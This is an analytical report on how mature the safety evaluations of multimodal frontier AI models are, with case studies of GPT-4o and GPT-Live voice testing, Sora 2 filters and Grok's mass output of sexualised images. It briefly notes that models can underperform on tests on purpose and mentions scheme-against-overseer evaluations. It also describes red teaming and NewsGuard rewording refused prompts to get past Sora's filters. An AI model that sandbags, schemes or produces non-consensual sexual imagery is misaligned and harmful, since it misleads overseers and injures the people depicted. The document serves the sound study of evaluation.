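# How Mature Are Evaluations of Multimodal and Frontier AI Models?

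## What an evaluation has to show, and why new modalities make it harder

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what it can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. Developers evaluate models before release, and governments and outside auditors run some evaluations of their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and what protections it needs. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

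Evaluators developed most of their early methods on text-only models. Frontier models now also process and generate speech, images and video, and operate computers for their users. Each new modality, or kind of input or output, gives a model new uses and new ways to cause harm, and the older tests cover only some of these uses and harms.

### From a test score to a claimed harm

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an evaluator gives a model software with a security flaw. To pass, the model must exploit the flaw to reach a hidden piece of text and then submit it. A fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule is a benchmark. Suppose a model passes eight tasks in ten, and someone concludes that it will make cyberattacks more common.

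A high score on a test of finding security flaws does not by itself show that a model can discover new ones. If the training data contained the tasks, the model may be reproducing a solution from memory. If the model can search the web, it may find a published description of the flaw, and the test then measures only skill at using known flaws. The evaluator can cut off web access, but real attackers have it, so doing this reduces the test's external validity, the degree to which its results hold outside the test.

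Linking a score to a harm also requires a threat model, which states who could cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where AI would change the outcome. Attacker profiles and numerical risk estimates are more elaborate forms of threat model. Gekker and colleagues work through a simple example in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries about software developers who work at critical infrastructure and have no security training. Such an insider can already program and knows the site, so testing the model's programming or its ability to research the target from outside would add little. The insider probably cannot move between machines on the network without detection, so that is the ability to test. A possible threshold for concern is code that spreads through the network and that standard security products would probably miss.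 Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because arguments over what counts as dangerous are much worse once the results are in.

### The chain of inference

Connecting an evaluation score to a harm requires separate evidence for three claims: the model can do the task, a person gains from having the model, and that gain changes the chance or size of a harm.

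To show that a model can do a task, evaluators need problems that were not in its training data, and they need to make a serious effort to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, tools, extra computing power and sometimes further training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. Once the evaluator has excluded memorised answers, a score is best read as the minimum the model can do. This makes reassuring results harder to trust than alarming ones, since a model may fail a task only because the evaluator prompted it badly.

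When models score near the top of a benchmark, it becomes saturated, meaning it can no longer separate them or rule out a danger. Some developers have already acted because tests could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker finding than evidence that the danger exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts prepared with nominees from over 30 countries, says that several developers added protections to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

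To find out whether a person gains, an evaluator measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. In the example, an evaluator could run a randomised controlled trial by recruiting developers without security training, randomly assigning them to get either the model or only ordinary web search, and comparing how far each group moves through a copy of the network. Model scores are a poor substitute for such a trial. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people did with its help, and another in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up while it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement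 and the effect can be negative.

Researchers disagree about what an uplift study should aim for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to take volunteers through a test protocol, after which the researchers decided that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for such studies. They wanted a detailed description of how people's behaviour changes, and argued that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go choice that needs a single answer. Gekker and colleagues assume the opposite, that evaluations inform clear-cut, high-stakes decisions. Their case is stronger for release decisions, because a description can show how a model helps, and may well improve the next trial, but cannot put an upper limit on how much the model helps.

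When a model acts on its own, there may be no person whose gain evaluators can measure, so they need evidence about what the model tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues call tests of this "alignment evaluations", as distinct from "dangerous capability evaluations". They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build, because a model that behaves well in a narrow setting may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

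The last claim, that the gain changes a harm, depends mostly on facts outside the model, including how many people would try, what else stands in their way, and how defenders respond. It also depends on safeguards, which are measures to prevent misuse such as refusals, filters and account checks. If ordinary security software catches the code that the insider's model writes, a large gain in skill may cause hardly any extra damage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the actual harm, and proposes estimating risk as severity times likelihood. Good estimates require records of what goes wrong when people use the models. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited for most AI risks, so the last claim is the least supported part of the chain.

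### Two maps from 2023

Researchers had seen much of this by 2023, and two papers with lead authors at Google DeepMind divided the problem differently. Shevlane and colleagues wrote about extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it applies them harmfully itself. This rule is cautious, and because it assumes misuse or harmful behavior, its verdict depends almost entirely on the capability test. They acknowledged that evaluators cannot foresee every route to disaster, that the market for outside audits was underdeveloped, and that people might trust the results too much.

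In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that capability tests cannot establish whether a system is safe, and proposed three layers of evaluation. In their misinformation example, evaluators at the capability layer measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on the reader and on whether the application labels synthetic content. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, such as lost trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether fact-checkers and other reliable institutions exist. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, but Weidinger and colleagues found that existing tests were concentrated at the capability layer.

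The layers roughly follow the chain of inference, except that the systemic layer also includes harms that no attacker intends. A threat model that assumes an attacker will not cover these harms.

### Why a new modality breaks old tests

The same survey, which extends to October 2023, found that 75% of safety evaluations for generative AI covered text output. Four covered audio and none covered video, even though systems could already generate convincing voices and music. That shortage has eased. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a content moderation model and reports tests on 15 benchmarks across text, images, video and audio. The remaining difficulties are more about what the tests can measure.

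A text test often measures something different in a new setting. Winogender and Winobias, two benchmarks from 2018, started as tests of how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers then adopted them as general tests of bias, and they later inspired checks of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Those checks used the same narrow notion of bias, the association of gender with occupation, although pictures can also stereotype people by age or religion. Images also have to include details that text can leave open. A model can write "wedding" without specifying whose customs it means, but a picture of a wedding has to show particular clothes and objects.

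Some harms arise only when modalities are combined. Weidinger and colleagues cite the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. They also give the example of ordinary footage of a military exercise paired with a soundtrack describing an invasion. Both examples would pass a test that checks each part separately.

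Automatic grading is also harder. A program can compare a text answer with a key, or a second language model can mark it. To grade speech the same way, evaluators transcribe the recording, but the transcript loses sarcasm and anything else conveyed by how a sentence sounds. It also loses the speaker's identity, so a cloned voice reading an innocent sentence looks harmless in the transcript. Image captions can add errors. If a captioning system tends to describe masked athletes as male, a bias test on the captions partly measures the captioning system's bias. A model that can grade sound or pictures directly avoids the conversion to text, but it may miss the same errors as the model under test, especially if both come from the same family, and an update to the grader can make old scores impossible to reproduce. Human graders are slow and expensive, and the work exposes them to disturbing material.

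Developers built many safeguards for text, and even there they have gaps. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that fail when a request is in a language that is rare in the training data, or when a harmful request is phrased in the past tense. A refusal learned from typed requests therefore may not carry over when the same request comes as speech or inside an image. *OmniGuard* treats this as an open research question and tests whether safety training in some modalities carries over to modalities left out of the training.

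A new modality can also complicate an uplift study. In the biology study, the AI system accepted video, voice and text, and its interface was less polished than those of public products, which worsened some of the protocol's problems. When participants struggle in such a trial, the cause may be the model or the software around it.

Finally, the output itself is sometimes the harm. Instructions for an attack do nothing until somebody carries them out, but a fake sexual video of a real person can injure that person as soon as it circulates, and making it takes no skill. Measuring uplift over many steps is therefore of little use here. The harm depends on how often the system produces such material despite its safeguards, and on how many people try. A filter that stops 99% of attempts still lets through 10,000 videos if users make a million attempts. Harmful content also doesn't have to look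 offensive. Weidinger and colleagues mention an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon and briefly moved the US stock market. A filter for sexual or violent content would probably have missed it.

### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three main reasons for it.

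Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything that users will do.

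Test results can be wrong in either direction, so a single correction factor would not help. A high score can overstate how useful a system is, because test tasks are tidier than real work. Tests can also understate danger, because the evaluator did not draw out everything the model can do or because the model performed below its ability, which experiments have shown is possible. The evidence in the 2026 report stops at December 2025, and its figures for what models can do are out of date, but none of these reasons for error depends on those figures.

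### Judging maturity

The maturity of an evaluation has a technical side and a nontechnical side. The technical side covers what evaluators measured and how well: the tasks, elicitation, grading and statistics. The nontechnical side covers whether the threat model was realistic and who did the testing, with what time, money, access and legal permission. An evaluation can be strong on one side and weak on the other. For example, a careful trial may address an attack nobody would attempt, and a team with an excellent threat model may get only a few days with a restricted version of the system.

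Five questions serve as a yardstick for both sides. Only the conclusion scores the cases on them; the sections before it supply the evidence.

1. **Did the evaluators state the threat?** Often they do not. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

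2. **Did the test measure it?** The answer can vary within a single benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of five safety benchmarks, found that they measured concrete categories of harm validly but failed substantially on harms that depend on norms or context.

3. **Did they report how uncertain the result was?** The same comparison found that scores depend on the testing protocol, so a bare percentage conceals a good deal. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, has a similar weakness: Bengio and colleagues note that results shift with the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the tools available.

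4. **Did the result match what happened later?** This is the most direct check on external validity, and it needs somebody to keep records after release. A lack of reported incidents means little where nobody collects reports.

5. **Could outsiders check it in time?** Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and much of that knowledge stays private. Governments have gained some access. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists voluntary testing arrangements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also calls for qualified examiners. Access and expertise help only if the budget and the release schedule leave room to use them, and a check that ends after release comes too late to inform the decision to release.

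## Speech: testing GPT-4o's voice mode with tests written for text

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024) covers a model that could listen and talk as well as read and write. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), ChatGPT's original voice feature had chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Text tests suited that design because the language model handled only text. GPT-4o did the whole job in a single neural network and answered in about a third of a second on average, close to the speed of human conversation. The sound of a user's voice could now affect the answer directly, but most of OpenAI's existing tests were in writing.

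### Turning text tests into speech

OpenAI reused those tests in four steps:

1. Take a written prompt from an existing test.
2. Have Voice Engine, OpenAI's text-to-speech system, read the prompt aloud.
3. Play the recording to GPT-4o, which answers in speech.
4. Score the words of the answer as text, ignoring how they sound.

In the last step of the safety tests, OpenAI used the same rule-based classifier it applied to written answers. OpenAI judged the audio itself only where it had to, as in tests for voice cloning.

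Reusing text tests for speech takes little effort and allows a direct comparison, since the model gets the same questions in writing and aloud. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned from text carried over strongly to speech. The average scores support this, but unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI gave no margin of error, so the rise could be real or due to chance.

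Converting text to speech also adds errors. Voice Engine may misread a prompt, so a wrong answer can come from either Voice Engine or GPT-4o. Equations, computer code and text that depends on its layout convert badly. OpenAI left out or rewrote such tasks, reasoning that people would seldom speak them to a voice assistant.

Much of the testing did not cover speech. OpenAI ran its hacking, biology and autonomy tests on the model's text abilities, and all 22 of its medical evaluations were in text too. It acknowledged that someone still had to check whether the medical results held in audio. Two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI had released it with text output only. They looked at whether it could carry out long tasks on a computer and whether it could scheme against its overseers, so their work did not check the voice mode.

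### What a synthetic speaker leaves out

OpenAI knew that Voice Engine might not sound like its users, and it ran one check on accents. It compared three of its official voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the varied voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI found no difference in the model's safety behaviour. However, Voice Engine generated the spoken prompts from samples of the speakers' voices. If it softened an accent, or removed the hesitations of someone speaking a second language, the test was easier than real use. The check also covered only English, and 27 voices are too few to say much about any one accent.

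OpenAI had only "anecdotal evidence" that poor recordings, background noise, echo and interruptions while the model was speaking weakened its safety behaviour, and it published no rates for any of these. A text test converted to speech is particularly bad at finding problems with interruptions, because it consists of one complete prompt followed by one complete answer.

Tone is even harder to test this way. A person in distress may say "I'm fine" in a voice that would worry a listener. A synthetic voice reading the same words tests only whether the model handles the words. OpenAI said its method might not capture intonation, emotional colouring or other people talking in the background.

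Scoring the transcript causes the same problem on the output side. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought such material might be more harmful spoken than written. The safeguard it described was a text classifier run on a transcript of the user's request. The classifier could catch explicit wording but had no access to the sound of the reply, which was the reason for the restriction. OpenAI reported no test results for this safeguard.

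### Tests built for the voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A transcript would not show this, so OpenAI needed to test the audio itself.

OpenAI limited the model to preset voices, made with voice actors, and built a classifier to enforce the limit. While the model speaks, the classifier compares the sound with the chosen voice and blocks the output if they do not match. OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on human recordings.

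OpenAI reported that the classifier had a recall of 1.0 both in English and in other languages, meaning it caught every real deviation in the test. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 elsewhere.

OpenAI did not give the number of clips, so it is hard to tell how reassuring the perfect recall is. By a standard rule of thumb, no misses in *n* trials is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That would be 3% after 100 clips and 0.3% after 1,000. The precision figure may not hold outside the test, because it depends on the mix of clips. Deviations are rare in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. OpenAI said it was cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary, which is hard to guess from a precision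 of 0.95.

Other new tests covered what the model infers from a voice. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice but still name the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers about quotations rose from 70% to 83%. Another test required the model to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to hedge about an accent, and its score there rose from 60% to 84%.

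The study of persuasion went further, because it measured the effect on listeners. Testers had worried that false information would be more convincing when the model spoke it with feeling. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, and measured how far AI audio clips and live AI conversations shifted their party preferences in hypothetical choices. The AI clips were 78% as effective as clips recorded by humans, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as conversations with a person. A week later, both AI effects were within one percentage point of zero. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk for persuasion, using thresholds it had set in advance. This is much better evidence than a score for the model's words, but it covers only political opinions and brief contact, and talking to the voice every day might have a different effect.

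### The outside red team

Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 outside testers tried to make GPT-4o fail. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages in total. In the first phase, ten testers tried early versions of the model in single exchanges. Thirty took part in the second phase and 65 in each of the last two. Testers did not use the real iPhone app or hold conversations in real time, as users would, until the final phase.

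The red teamers' findings prompted several of the new tests, and OpenAI reused some of their recordings to test its safeguards on a variety of voices. This is a good use of red teaming because people find the problems, which can then be tracked with repeatable tests. But OpenAI did not publish how often the red teamers succeeded, so outsiders can judge the size of the effort but not how well the model withstood it.

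### Emotional reliance: named in 2024, tested in 2025

Some early users spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless, but warned that people might come to rely on the model emotionally and need less human company. It added that a humanlike voice could make this more likely. OpenAI discussed this under societal impacts without scoring it, and said it would study the risk further. Its converted tests would not have helped much, because they grade one answer at a time and dependence develops over weeks.

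The study came out the following March as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It was a four-week randomised controlled trial with 981 people. Seven of the authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, and all four from OpenAI had worked on safety for GPT-4o. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, and crossed these with open-ended, personal and non-personal conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

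The trial's reported findings changed between versions. OpenAI's summary described differences between the groups; for example, non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. They did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it.

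So the trial gives no good evidence that a voice makes people more dependent than text does. It also does not show that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

The lack of an effect is also weak reassurance. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each way of interacting, and a simple comparison between two groups would reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. Rare but serious cases would be very hard to detect. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a sample of 981 people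 would contain one or two of them.

In that publication, dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, 445 days (about fourteen and a half months) after the GPT-4o card named the risk. The paper on the trial had appeared 229 days after the card. OpenAI included the new test in its baseline evaluations for the next release, GPT-5.1, in November.

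The delay mattered because OpenAI released a major model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on the new test for two versions of ChatGPT's default model. The August version, which OpenAI launched before the test existed and tested later, scored 0.507. The October version scored 0.976. The August score shows a large weakness that a test at launch would have revealed and that OpenAI reduced within weeks. It doesn't mean that half of all such conversations went wrong, because OpenAI built the test from hard cases.

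The October score, which came from automated graders, probably overstates how well the problem has been solved. When clinicians reviewed 507 answers to difficult conversations, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o. The two figures use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable, but a 42% reduction still leaves more than half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o gave. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics, so it is unclear what a score near 100% would mean.

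More fundamentally, the test grades the model's replies, not what happens to the user. A model could pass by giving an approved answer every time, gently recommending human company, to someone who talks to it for four hours a day. Yet Fang and colleagues linked heavier use to worse outcomes.

### Voice models in 2026

Newer benchmarks come closer to real conversation. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for its voice model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live describes two of them. Big Bench Audio has 1,000 recordings of speech or natural sounds, each with a written question. Audio MultiChallenge tests whether a model can follow instructions through a long spoken dialogue, stay consistent, and cope when speakers correct themselves mid-sentence. Both measure ability rather than safety. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) describes safety evaluations and red teaming in general terms, and for known limitations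 it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the company's general-purpose model.

OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1 in July 2026 to replace Advanced Voice Mode, which had grown out of GPT-4o's speech. The new model listens and talks at the same time, so it can murmur agreement, wait through a pause or stop when the user does. OpenAI had people compare the two systems in five- to ten-minute conversations and judge interruptions and flow, which a transcript can't show. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 about 76% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article on the deeplearning.ai site.

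The same article reports a rise from 45.3% to 84.2% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-Live-1 passes difficult questions to a separate text model, at the time GPT-5.5, and reads out the answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from the text model. In this respect, the design has moved back towards the old chain of separate systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has two new sets of safety tests for voice. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share them. The other uses prompts that OpenAI wrote to target difficult cases and then converted to speech, much as it did in 2024. Each score below is the share of acceptable answers.

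| Category | Real users: Advanced Voice Mode | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

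Failures on illicit behaviour fell from 26% to 3% with real users' prompts and from 37% to 3% with synthetic ones. But some of the gains may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It built the tests around cases that the older models had handled badly, and a different model would do better on some of those by chance.

Despite that advantage, the failure rate for emotional reliance rose from 12% to 18% on the real users' prompts, while it fell from 28% to 9% on the synthetic ones. OpenAI described the increase as not statistically significant, but it did not publish the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the test was large enough to detect a real increase. OpenAI attributes the difference between the sets to real conversations being longer and more ambiguous, and to some users being persistent. Attachment develops in that kind of conversation, so the result on real users' prompts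 deserves more weight. It came 23 months after OpenAI first raised the concern about GPT-4o's voice, and the company was only then rolling out longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance after launch.

Several limits from 2024 remain. Real recordings should include the accents, noise and tone that Voice Engine left out, but OpenAI describes transcribing the audio before generating the model's response, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the recordings added little beyond realistic wording. The card reports no scores by accent or noise level, no precision or recall for detecting unauthorised voices, and no tests of the harm a tone of voice can do. The model may still speak some languages with a non-native accent, a fault the red team had already noticed in GPT-4o.

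OpenAI's red team tried audio-specific disturbances, impersonation and childlike voices over three rounds, without the outer layer of safeguards. OpenAI reported that its fixes held up, but gave neither the number of testers nor their success rate. It published more about its red team in 2024. OpenAI does publish success rates for text attacks. In the October 2025 addendum, known techniques for getting around refusals still drew a disallowed answer from the updated GPT-5 in about 2% to 4% of attempts, depending on the topic. The GPT-Live card has no equivalent figure for attacks through audio.

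These gaps matter more as the models spread beyond ChatGPT. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, from October 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced that outside developers could use the July model, connect it to telephone lines and have it pass difficult work to another company's text model. OpenAI's published tests covered GPT-Live-1 working with OpenAI's own models, and part of the safety case was that delegated work would reflect those models' safety training. That argument doesn't apply when the work goes to another company's model, so a developer would have to test the combination again. Phone calls also bring back the poor sound and background noise that seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards in 2024. OpenAI says the new model handles noise better, but that claim is about keeping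 the conversation going, and the July card doesn't measure whether the model's refusals remain reliable when the sound is poor.

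## Images and video of real people: Sora 2 and Grok

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound from a written description. Three months later, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. OpenAI had tested its safeguards and published the scores, but they did not cover a kind of misuse that outsiders demonstrated within weeks. xAI had considered sexual misuse in advance and rated the risk as low.

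### OpenAI's tests of Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the new model made videos that mislead or use a person's likeness without permission a more serious danger. It also lists sexual content, violence, self-harm, terrorist material, child abuse imagery and risks to teenage users. This is a list of harms more than a threat model, since it doesn't describe who would cause them or how hard those people would try.

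OpenAI dealt with part of the list by limiting the product. At launch, users could not upload videos, and OpenAI restricted uploads of images that showed a realistic person. Sora was meant to refuse written requests for public figures. Other real people could appear only if they had opted in through a feature called cameo. OpenAI also added two sets of filters. One checked the prompt before Sora generated anything. The other checked the finished video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound, but again not the voice itself.

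Outside testers from OpenAI's Red Team Network then tried to get the system to produce sexual, extremist, violent and politically persuasive videos, uploaded forbidden material and looked for ways around the filters. OpenAI adjusted its filters and blocklists in response. It did not publish how many testers took part or how often they succeeded.

The scores come from a separate test, which OpenAI built out of the red team's work:

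1. Collect thousands of hostile prompts and sort them by policy area.
2. Run them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to do whatever the prompt asks.
3. Grade the videos that come out.
4. Run the filters from the public product on that material and count their mistakes.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
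| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The middle column gives the filters' recall, the share of unsafe videos they stopped. A score of 96% for sexual content means that they missed 4% of the unsafe videos in that category. The share of all Sora videos that are pornographic also depends on what users ask for. The scores don't measure how many requests for pornography succeeded either, because OpenAI labels them "at output", and the prompt filter would have stopped some requests earlier. The last column shows how often the filters blocked harmless videos. The self-harm filters missed only 0.3% of unsafe videos but blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, the highest rate of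 false alarms in the table.

Deceptive videos and child abuse imagery are on OpenAI's list of dangers but have no row in the table. The political persuasion row comes closest to covering deception, but persuasive videos can be truthful and many deceptive ones aren't political. OpenAI explained that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for a classifier to detect. It relied instead on marking the videos with a visible moving watermark and with metadata in C2PA, an industry format that records where a file came from. The card includes no test of whether the watermark would survive or whether viewers would take notice of it.

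### Sixteen false claims out of twenty

In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) of NewsGuard tested what the table leaves out. NewsGuard keeps a database of false claims spreading online. On 14 October 2025, two analysts set aside six claims about named public officials and typed the 20 most recent of the rest into Sora, each as a plain statement. When Sora refused, they reworded the prompt up to twice, for instance by asking for a news report or replacing a word that might have triggered the filter.

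Sora made a video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. It initially refused the other nine, but made videos for five of them after the prompts were reworded. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. Others showed the invented event directly, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Sora made videos for all five claims that had started with Russian influence operations.

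NewsGuard's 80% failure rate is compatible with OpenAI's filters catching 95% or more of unsafe videos, because the two tests hardly overlap. A video of a newsreader calmly announcing something untrue contains no nudity, gore or hate, so it could pass filters with a perfect score in every row of OpenAI's table. NewsGuard counted such a video as a failure. It arguably broke OpenAI's rules too, since a spokesman told Rubinson and Chomnalez that the rules forbid misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, but OpenAI had published no score for that rule.

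The units also differ. OpenAI counted individual videos that its filters missed, while NewsGuard counted claims and allowed three attempts at each. NewsGuard left out public officials, whom OpenAI protected most heavily, so NewsGuard's figure is not a rate for political falsehoods in general.

Twenty claims is also a small sample. By a standard calculation, 16 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 92%, and the first-attempt figure of 55% is consistent with a rate of 34% to 74%. These ranges allow only for chance, and NewsGuard chose recent claims rather than a random sample. Still, the finding that Sora would readily make false news holds even at the bottom of the range.

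NewsGuard judged for itself how convincing the videos were, and noticed lip movements that did not quite match the words. Three Sora videos that went viral in early October are better evidence of whether people believe such videos. They supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters, and drew millions of views with the watermark still on them. Many users seemed to think they were real, which is a problem for a safeguard that depends on viewers understanding a watermark. NewsGuard also found a free online tool that removed the mark in about four minutes, leaving some blurring behind.

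Sora's safeguards were changing at the time. On 10 October, a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a figure resembling Volodymyr Zelensky, whom Sora would not depict when asked for him by name. The same request failed on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, so NewsGuard's result still covers only one fortnight.

### Grok: 4.4 million images in nine days

Grok would edit photographs of real people without their consent, a capability OpenAI had held back. Anyone on X could reply to a post, mention @Grok and ask for a change to the picture. @Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread.

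*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) used data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X, to count the images Grok posted there. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by eye. The Times estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised, and called this figure conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group that Musk has sued, randomly sampled 20,000 images from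 29 December to 8 January. It put the share at 65%, or just over three million images.

The difference is too large to be sampling error, because a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about one percentage point. The Center counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and treated any revealing clothing as sexual, including swimwear, so some ordinary beach pictures would count. Neither estimate measured consent. Its absence is what makes the images abusive, but it cannot be determined from the pictures. The figures are best read as a range for sexualised images of all kinds, most of which probably showed people who had not consented.

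The Center's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to more than 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging ages from pictures could widen it.

A third sample comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. It contains 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering for content. A Google Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 supported its figures. People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of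 them very young. Only 6% of all the images showed public figures.

### After the fixes

xAI became aware of the problem on 28 December. On 8 January it blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. In a second sample, from 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

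The fall is too large to dismiss, but the new filters may not explain all of it. Subscribers made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, so the second sample came from a different group of users. Conger and colleagues also found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Depending on how AI Forensics defined minimal clothing, some of the abuse may have moved outside the category it was counting.

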